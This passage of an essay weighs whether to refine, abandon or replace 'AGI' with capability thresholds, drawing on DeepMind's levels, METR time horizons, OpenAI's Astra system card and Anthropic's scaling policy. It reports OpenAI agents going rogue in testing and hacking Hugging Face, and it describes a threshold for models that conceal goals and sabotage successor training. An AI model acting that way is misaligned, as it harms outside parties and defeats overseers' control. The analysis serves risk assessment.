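| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; targeted manipulation |
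| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to AI characters; rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does smaller parts | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5. Agent | AI works alone | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | AI that pursues the wrong goals; concentration of power |

A more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. A hospital could have an Expert AGI and use it only for advice. Separating autonomy from capability is an advantage over a definition of AGI alone, because it identifies something the people running a system can control.

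The pairings are predictions, however, and Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. GPT-6 Astra is hard to fit to these pairings. Nobody can place it exactly on the scale without a standard set of tests, which Morris and colleagues don't supply. If it is "Competent AGI", for example, the table pairs it with working alongside people as an equal, yet OpenAI slowed its release over hacking skills that might not need step-by-step human guidance. The framework does allow a general system to be far above its overall level at particular tasks. Morris and colleagues also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter, and that gaining expertise in chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning could be dangerous. In both cases, an assessor has to look at the particular skills because the overall level is of little help.

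### Is the concept already clear enough?

Some people think the concept of AGI needs little repair because we can already recognize AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that the leading language models of the time were already AGI. A narrow system does the tasks its engineers trained it for, whereas these models could attempt almost any information task that someone could put into words, including tasks their designers had never imagined. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but general-purpose. Morris and colleagues reply that, to count as AGI, a system also has to be reliably good at the tasks it attempts.

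By 2026, AI systems were much better. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They argue that people don't need an exact boundary to recognize that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation and basic literacy, expert work such as winning gold medals at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that language models have reached the first two. Few people reach the third, and we still consider the rest generally intelligent.

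Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a gigantic table with a stored answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to a theory of intelligence, but it matters little for risk assessment, because a table that contained working instructions for starting a pandemic would be just as dangerous. Daniel Story raised the more troublesome objection that Chen and colleagues first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics bring up tasks that involve a body, they call the demand biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, also describes them slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". If careful writers can shift meanings within five pages, the concept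 is not yet clear enough to use without a definition.

Even if they are right, a concept that covers every leading model since 2023 can't be used to distinguish a model that is useless at hacking from one that might break into a power grid. "Computer" is a perfectly clear concept too, but it wouldn't help anyone decide when to raise an alarm.

Chen and colleagues also leave autonomy out of intelligence, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes it and locates the danger where high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence coincide. Carnap's method allows both approaches, because several replacements for one vague concept can coexist if they serve different purposes. Carnap, for example, separated two senses of "confirmation": making a claim more likely and making it likely. A positive test that raises the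 chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis only in the first sense. Mixing the two senses had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and separating them removed it.

Giving each definition its own name could likewise separate the conflicting verdicts on Astra. A risk assessor has good reason to want a definition that includes autonomy, since a system that acts unasked can do things that an oracle can't. But an oracle that answers a terrorist's questions is also dangerous, so even this definition leaves out part of the threat.

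### Two systems with the same score

Systems with very different abilities can get the same overall score. Suppose system A scores 60% in all ten of the domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. System B scores zero in long-term memory storage, vision, hearing and speed, and 100% in the other six, which include general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. If the domains are weighted equally, both systems score 60% overall. This example is simplified, because the real domains overlap.

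System A is mediocre at everything. It makes mistakes in any long calculation, but it can see, hear and remember some of what it learns, so a company might use it in thousands of ordinary jobs, where its errors would add up. System B is slow and forgets each conversation when it ends. It would do badly in an ordinary job, but it could do much of the hard thinking for someone planning a cyberattack.

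Hendrycks and colleagues know about this problem. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead, using a family of means that penalize weak domains to different degrees:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

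Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. System A gets 60% at every setting, while system B drops from 60% to zero as p falls. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. Fourati's 58% is a point higher than the published total.

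This new measure is also partly arbitrary. Fourati replaces zero scores with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing the zeros with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati also argues that the 24% fits GPT-5's low scores on ARC-AGI-2 better than the ordinary average does, but this compares a few percentages on a test where Astra now scores 95%.

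A simpler fix is to require a minimum score in every domain. If the minimum is 50%, system A passes and system B fails. This correctly identifies A as the more general system, but B could give more help to someone trying to break into a bank. Penalizing weaknesses more heavily makes a score a better measure of generality, but also makes it easier to overlook a dangerous strength.

Publishing the profile avoids that mistake, since everyone can see system B's strengths. But the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so Astra can't score higher there, even if it is much better. Many of the most dangerous abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected computers, are well beyond that level. The percentiles that Burnell and colleagues propose go further, but few people in a representative sample of adults could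 find such flaws, so a system could beat 99% of them and still be unable to do it. Burnell and colleagues also point out that their profile omits propensities, such as willingness to take risks, and that it can't replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

### Values in the weights

Critics can object that any choice of weights imposes one side's answer to a dispute about values. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are only one of many reasonable options. With other weights, system B's score could be almost anything. It would score 50% if its four missing abilities carried half the total weight, and 90% if they carried a tenth. System A would score 60% under any weights. Publishing a system's range of scores under different weights would therefore show how uneven it is, without requiring agreement on the weights.

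The defenders' best reply is that standard-setters often choose weights openly. Statisticians calculate inflation by weighting prices according to what households spend. They publish those weights, so a pensioner who spends far more than average on heating can see why the official rate doesn't match the rise in their bills, and can argue for a different index. If no one writes down the weights in a definition of AGI, people who use the term still have some in mind, but others can't inspect them.

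Morris and colleagues at DeepMind modeled their AGI levels on the driving-automation levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as evidence that such a scale can anchor regulation and industry practice. But the SAE levels specify what the driver still has to do, such as watching the road constantly at level 2, rather than adding up scores for steering and braking. This makes them a better precedent for the autonomy scale than for a weighted total. Standards bodies also have procedures for revising their standards. Aguilera Briones finds that there is no established procedure for changing DeepMind's levels, but that having several levels makes it harder to move the goalposts on AGI.

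### Forecasts, triggers and public warnings

Forecasting gains the most from a better definition. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott (2025) give a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95% on the ten-domain test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Anyone who disputes this forecast is disputing the same event, which is a great improvement on arguing over dates for "AGI". However, a system could reach 95% with only half marks for memory storage, so the forecast is still about something short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people who grade systems by hand to reach different totals, so forecasters would have to agree on a grader in advance.

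The new definition is much less useful for setting triggers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose it as a trigger for every danger. They separately define "Pandemic AI", which can create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and they note that such systems may arrive before AGI. Astra probably scores below 100%, so a trigger set at that score would not have fired while OpenAI was delaying the release over Astra's hacking skills. Morris and colleagues lean towards including tests of dangerous abilities in an AGI benchmark, and suggest matching some of them to the safety levels in the policy of Anthropic, another leading developer. That could work, but the results on those tests would then trigger new safeguards, whatever the system's overall level. Making the tests public might also help malicious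 people train systems to pass them.

A fixed definition would at least help the public by giving newspapers a standard to check companies' announcements against. But a full profile is harder to report than a single number, and a single number is easy to misread. Khoja and Hiscott's article appeared under the line "we're already halfway to AGI". GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned slightly more than half the points. The remaining points may be much harder to get, so more than half the work and the waiting could still lie ahead. The score also doesn't show that the model was half as dangerous as AGI would be.

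## The case for abandoning AGI

Some critics think the real problem with AGI is the hopes, fears and money that people have attached to the word, and that no new definition will detach them. Others think AGI doesn't refer to anything that could be defined. Both groups want people to abandon AGI, but it matters whether they mean the word, the concept or the goal.

### Six traps

The most detailed case for abandoning AGI is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors. They think that making AGI the goal that guides the whole field makes researchers worse at choosing what to work on, because it aggravates six problems, or "traps", that AI research already has.

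The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word for different goals. When journalists repeat a company's claims about AGI without asking what the company means by the term, readers come away thinking that researchers agree on what they are trying to build. The complaint is about hidden disagreement, not disagreement itself. People who study fairness in algorithms also disagree about what fairness is, but most of them now know that they do.

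The second trap is "supercharging bad science". Experimenters with a vague goal can count almost any result as progress. In one of the paper's examples, a team presented a model's ability to link objects in a picture to their wider context as evidence of "imagination". Vague goals also make it easier to try many things and report one that works as if testing it had been the original plan.

Researchers are "presuming value-neutrality" when they treat a choice between values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite attempts to define universal intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula rests on a judgment that collecting reward across many environments is the ability that matters, but its mathematical form makes that judgment easy to miss.

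In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives determine which goals a field adopts. For decades, most researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules people write by hand. The rush towards AGI could be a similar mistake. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are wary even of Chollet's ARC tests, because media attention turns them into another score for companies to chase.

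Calling a system general lets developers put off deciding what it is for. The term "generality debt" compares this to technical debt, which is what programmers call shortcuts in code that take more work to fix later. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but, as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have pointed out, a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no such conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, from doing many tasks to doing things that surprise people, so the word alone doesn't make clear what a system is meant to do.

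The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is that the people a technology affects have little say in its makers' goals. Image-recognition software used by large technology companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the failure was still occurring more than eight years after the press first reported it. On this view, AGI makes the problem worse because companies promise a system for everyone while only the few that can afford enough computing power decide what to build.

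Much of this argument concerns which research deserves money and effort. A field could escape the goal lottery and include everyone, and still build something dangerous. Generality debt and the illusion of consensus apply more directly to risk assessment. An assessor who doesn't know what a system is for will struggle to list the ways it might fail, and the illusion of consensus can affect forecasters as easily as researchers.

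Even if AGI is a bad goal, the concept can still be useful for describing a hazard. Public health officials need the concept of a pandemic even though nobody should aim to cause one. If several very rich companies are trying to build machines that can do nearly everything people do, someone has to work out what happens if they succeed.

### Why a better definition would not be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically, because a vague goal lets developers settle the details to suit themselves while outsiders assume the system does something it doesn't. A hospital's software team, for instance, might aim for summaries of patients' records that doctors rarely have to correct. They also recommend that the field pursue many goals and spread its computing power more evenly among them, and that more people help set those goals, including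 users, people from other disciplines, and the workers who label the data.

They also respond to the proposal to keep AGI and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues with making disagreements about AGI explicit, and they admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal, for three reasons.

One argument for abandoning AGI, rather than defining it more precisely, is that many people embrace it because they want a single, unifying vision for the field, and a more precise vision would still be a single one. This is a fair point about research, but it matters little for risk assessment, where people can track AGI alongside a dozen other hazards.

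Another reason is that AGI has acquired a cultural significance that doesn't depend on how well anyone defines it. Because "intelligence" and "generality" seem useful for every need, people can project a paradise or a catastrophe onto AGI and then ask for more money and power. This reason does apply to risk assessment, especially to informing the public. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for this claim but don't measure it, though the "halfway to AGI" line on Khoja and Hiscott's article is slight evidence for it.

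Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' remaining reason is that technology should benefit people, and that researchers chasing AGI lose sight of this. If the field must have an overarching goal, they would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings". What counts as benefiting people is at least as contested as what counts as AGI. A tool that lets one nurse do the work of three may benefit the patients but not the other two nurses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this difficulty and want democratic procedures to settle it, but people could use such procedures to settle the meaning of AGI too.

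### Phlogiston

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues more radically that AGI is a scientific idea that research has made obsolete, like phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things burn by giving off a substance called phlogiston. The theory explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can hold only so much phlogiston), but metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier showed that they were combining with oxygen. Chemists then abandoned the concept of phlogiston rather than looking for a better definition of it.

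The comparison with phlogiston challenges people who hope that careful measurement will make AGI a precise concept, as it did for temperature. Phlogiston didn't exist, so no amount of care would have produced a good way to measure it. The uneven abilities of AI systems may be a warning like the weight that metals gained when burnt, which was evidence against phlogiston. If general intelligence were one thing that a machine could have more or less of, we wouldn't expect GPT-5's scores to differ so much between domains.

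This argument works well against anyone who *explains* what a model can do by saying that it has general intelligence. It works less well against most definitions of AGI, which describe performance without positing a cause for it. "A machine that matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks" is more like "a vehicle that can cross any terrain" than like "phlogiston". Such a vehicle might never exist, and "any terrain" needs spelling out, but no discovery in chemistry or psychology could show that the phrase was about nothing. Giving up the concept of AGI also wouldn't remove any danger from highly capable machines, just as giving up phlogiston didn't make fires less dangerous.

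### Is anything general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning and is Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects to the word "general" in AGI because he thinks no intelligence is general, including ours. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they rarely notice the problems they can't think about.

LeCun supports this argument by counting possible visual tasks. Suppose an eye sends the brain two signals, each on or off. There are four possible patterns, and 16 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". With three signals there are eight patterns and 256 ways, and with n signals there are 2^(2^n) ways. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, so even if each carried only an on-or-off signal, there would be 2^(2^1,000,000) possible visual tasks. A brain has far too few connections to represent more than a vanishingly small share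 of them. LeCun also imagines scrambling the fibres, so that neighbouring points in a scene no longer arrive side by side. The brain would receive the same information, but it would probably be hopeless at seeing, because it is specialized for the arrangement it has.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can do everything, but that people have used much the same brains to hunt, play chess and build aircraft. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that "general" is a poor name for "human-level" because humans are so specialized.

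That answer gives away most of what matters for risk. Nearly all of LeCun's uncountable tasks are arbitrary sortings of noise that nobody will ever want done. A machine exactly as specialized as a human being could still replace people in the way that Gubrud feared. LeCun's argument is a good reason to dislike the name, and a reason to ask "general over which tasks?", but it doesn't show that machines with our range would be safe. (Whether their abilities really do rise together is a separate, empirical matter.)

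### A milestone with no consequences

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that not much would follow if a company met some definition of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose arrival was unmistakable and immediately changed what governments had to do. An announcement of AGI wouldn't give businesses, legislators or safety researchers a reason to do anything in particular. Economic effects would depend on how quickly people found uses for the system and reorganized their work around it, which took decades with electricity. The danger wouldn't arrive with the announcement either, because it depends on what people let the system control as well as what the system can do.

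Brockman's announcement of an AGI era in September 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since nobody had to do anything in response. But they also deny that *any* capability threshold brings sudden effects, which looks doubtful after what happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked it. OpenAI slowed parts of its research and delayed a major training run, as Altman explained in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. The model behind the agents was unreleased, and nobody had reorganized an office around it or put it in charge of anything outside OpenAI, so slow adoption gave Hugging Face no protection.

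Still, the incident is no reason to keep AGI as a milestone, because people could describe the breach, and OpenAI could respond to it, without deciding whether the model was AGI.

### Money, power and marketing

Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, care less about what AGI means than about what people do with the word. In their account, talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words look ready to run social services or do science by itself, and powerful people then use that prospect as an excuse. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, has suggested not worrying about the emissions from AI because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also say that promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge data-center project announced in January 2025, and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. (The Senate took it out.)

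There is plenty of evidence that the term AGI has commercial uses. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) describes a 2019 public interview in which a journalist asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman said the company had no idea, and that it had told investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that by March 2025 many researchers regarded company leaders' predictions of imminent human-level AI as "marketing spin".

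Altman now agrees, at least some of the time. In an interview published in January 2025, he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, but that same month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term was not "useful", and Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, described a whole industry dropping it. On the launch episode of the journalist Alex Heath's podcast Sources, scheduled for 1 September 2026, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported. Two days later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Altman has also used the term himself, telling customers at a preview of Astra that a model inventing things that matter would be "a very AGI-like thing", according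 to Axios.

Altman has something to gain from the "marketing term" remark, so it is weaker evidence than a confession would be. A company that profited from inflating a term can later profit from dropping it. If AGI is irrelevant, nobody can hold OpenAI to its charter's promise about a rival that comes close to AGI first. The term had also appeared in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Companies can exaggerate a danger that is real, as sellers of burglar alarms do, so the hype doesn't show that there is nothing to fear. In the week of the Astra launch, Altman also told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters". That too could be salesmanship, but the Hugging Face breach had happened, and it was hardly good publicity. Hanna and Bender advise readers to ask anyone who talks about the promise *or threat* of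 AGI what problems they want to paper over. That question is useful for examining a speaker's motives, but not for finding out whether the threat is real. Their description of chatbots as proficient only at predicting words is also hard to reconcile with what Astra can do.

People who would abandon the concept have two replies. Attention is limited, so a legislator who spends the year on a hypothetical machine may neglect people harmed by an existing one. And we can describe any real danger in the warnings without using the word "AGI", as with Hugging Face. The first reply may not hold for every legislator, since one alarmed by AGI might also support rules that help with present harms. The second is much harder to answer.

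### When should a word go?

The philosopher Herman Cappelen makes this kind of argument about "democracy" in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), which proposes that we stop using the word. Two people can agree that a country holds fair elections and that its government controls the press, yet still argue over whether it is a democracy. Because the word carries approval, rulers of every kind claim it. Cappelen thinks it would be better to say who votes, on what, and what the winners may do. On this view, we should abandon a word when it lacks a settled meaning, causes verbal disputes and misleads people, and when plainer words can replace it.

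AGI clearly meets the condition about meaning. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't think Astra is AGI. The reason Johnson gave Information Age is that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The meanings of "AGI" aren't converging, which weakens the defense that the term has had only about 25 years to settle, while "democracy" has had 2,500.

Verbal disputes are easy to find too. David Chalmers, another philosopher, suggests testing for them by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first language models. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks today's machines don't qualify, since a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to train on the whole Internet or use so much computing power on a simple question. Without the word "AGI", Agüera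 y Arcas is saying that the models are broad and Bach is saying that they are inefficient, and both could be right.

Some arguments about AGI don't dissolve this way. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a claim about the world that people could settle by testing Astra and some eight-year-olds. A dispute over when machines will be able to do most office jobs wouldn't dissolve either.

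The term AGI also misleads people, most obviously when they hear it as a claim about consciousness or superintelligence. But abandoning it could mislead people too. Someone who reads that OpenAI's chief executive considers AGI a marketing term may well conclude that the dangers are marketing. Goldman's 2025 headline about AGI going out of fashion had to add that worries about very powerful AI remained. The move away from the term lasted about a year, which suggests that a word this useful to salespeople won't disappear just because careful writers give it up.

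So the argument depends on whether plainer words can replace "AGI". For a trigger they clearly can, since "finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance" is far better than "AGI". Gubrud's threat is more difficult. We could call it "machines that can do nearly all the work people now do", and everyone would understand. But that phrase classifies systems in much the same way as "AGI", so anyone who adopts it is still using the concept.

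Abandoners can accept this and still think the change worthwhile. "AGI has arrived" sounds like a complete statement, whereas a listener told that "machines can now do nearly all the work people do" is likely to ask whether that includes plumbing, and how well, how cheaply and with how much supervision the machines work. A speaker who wants to raise money or sound an alarm then has to answer. To justify abandoning the concept as well, abandoners would have to show that no serious danger depends on a machine's being able to do so many different things, and neither the six traps nor the evidence of hype shows that.

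## The case for replacing AGI with capability thresholds

"AGI" is easiest to replace with plainer words when it is used as a trigger, and AI companies have already written many of the replacements. Their frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds and link each one to a response, such as new safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies didn't write these documents to replace the concept of AGI (OpenAI uses both), but a risk assessor could use thresholds in its place. The argument for doing so is that harm comes from particular abilities, so someone who can name those abilities and test for them doesn't need to decide whether a system is generally intelligent.

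### From a threat to a safeguard

Biological weapons are a good example of how a threshold works because OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers every step.

OpenAI starts with the threat that a novice might make a dangerous pathogen that experts already know how to make. It hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices today is laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by practice and rarely write down. A model's ability to help a beginner whose experiment has gone wrong is therefore more important to watch for than its knowledge of facts about viruses.

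OpenAI then chose four tests of this ability. For one of them, biologists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, added realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. Twelve other experts answered the same questions, and OpenAI set the pass mark at their 80th-percentile score, 36%.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
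|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many questions like these, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. The last column therefore counts every refusal as correct, which gives the highest score Astra could have reached. The result of the hands-on knowledge test depends on this choice. Counting refusals as correct will sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is, but underestimating a dangerous model would leave it without safeguards.

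OpenAI's "High" threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Passing a test is evidence that a model has this ability, but someone still has to judge whether the results together show that it does. Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. OpenAI adds that studies of how much a model helps people in a real laboratory could change this conclusion.

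The High rating requires safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and uses a fast program to spot conversations about biology and pass them to a second model, which blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also ban users, and it gives vetted life-science organizations wider access. It worries less about a single bad answer because it expects a novice to need tailored help at many steps. The description of the threat therefore shapes the safeguards as well as the tests.

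The level above High is Critical, which a model reaches in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI thinks the obstacles at this level include inventing and designing a pathogen, so it uses different tests. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells, using unpublished laboratory results. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after surveying outside experts. Even a version of Astra without the usual refusals scored 0.45, and Astra also fell short on the other three tests.

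### Autonomy in hours of human work

The best-known measure of autonomy is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with others at METR, proposed it because scores on ordinary benchmarks were hard to interpret in practical terms.

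METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It relies on estimates for the rest. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. We can write the curve like this:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

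- *p* is the chance that the model completes the task.
- *t* is the time people need for it.
- *h* is the model's time horizon.
- *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the right-hand side is 1, so the chance of success is one half. If a model has a four-hour horizon and β is 1, its odds of success are four to one (80%) on a one-hour task and one to four (20%) on a 16-hour task.

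In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models then improved so quickly that METR ran short of long tasks and warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached only about five hours by the time OpenAI released Astra.

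The name "time horizon" is a little misleading. The horizon measures how hard a task is, so a horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can be left alone for a week. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The comparison is also with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced employee.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the results. Models do worse when the work requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for the November update, and that its staff found none of the results useful. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon of "a week" describes one kind of work,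 not a general level of ability.

Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This caveat applies mainly to the early part of the trend, because outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed.

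The time horizon isn't a threshold yet, because METR doesn't say how long a horizon would be dangerous or what anyone should do about it. A developer could add both. Anthropic once checked its models against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026).

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger in words instead. One threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing. It applies once such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the first examples inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors.

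This threshold depends on a model's access as well as its abilities, which addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point about what people let a system control. Anthropic can keep a model below the threshold by giving it less access, whatever its abilities.

### When AI does the research

The concern about self-improvement is that AI could do the work of AI researchers and produce better AI, which would then speed up further research. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only AI research, which is easier to assess and probably suits current models best. Faster AI research could also bring on all the other dangers covered by Anthropic's policy very quickly.

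In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, a model can meet this threshold in either of two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means no more than five times what those staff cost. This allowance lets Anthropic respond while the AI is still more expensive than the staff. Because the replacement has to be complete, a system that wrote all the code and ran all the experiments but needed people to choose the experiments wouldn't qualify.

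The other route is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

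Anthropic gives a worked example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as nine times the computing power:

- One normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
- Two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81

If the rate of progress doubles, two normal years' progress happens in one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so the yearly gain rises from ninefold to about 81-fold, rather than to 18-fold.

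If computing power still only triples, meeting this threshold requires methods to become 27 times as efficient in a year, or three normal years' worth of improvement. Researchers must speed up by even more than methods do, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model that treats labor and computing power for experiments as equally important. In that model, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much research labor. A company whose researchers had only become twice as productive would therefore be well short of the threshold. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers noticed that the earlier wording allowed either interpretation.

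Anthropic may already have met the threshold. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the condition about acceleration. Days later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But more evidence could settle the dispute, which is about how fast progress is and what is causing it.

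Once a model meets this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and a report that at least one outside expert will review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it can't commit to all of them alone.

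OpenAI also tests for self-improvement. It gave Astra 41 real problems that had come up in OpenAI's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32, which is still below the High threshold.

### Weapons and hacking

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make weapons that already exist. The higher one covers models that could help make new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

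Anthropic suggests comparing what such a team could do with the new model to what it could have done with the best AI of 2023. If assessors instead compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look small, even though the steps together could give a team everything it needed.

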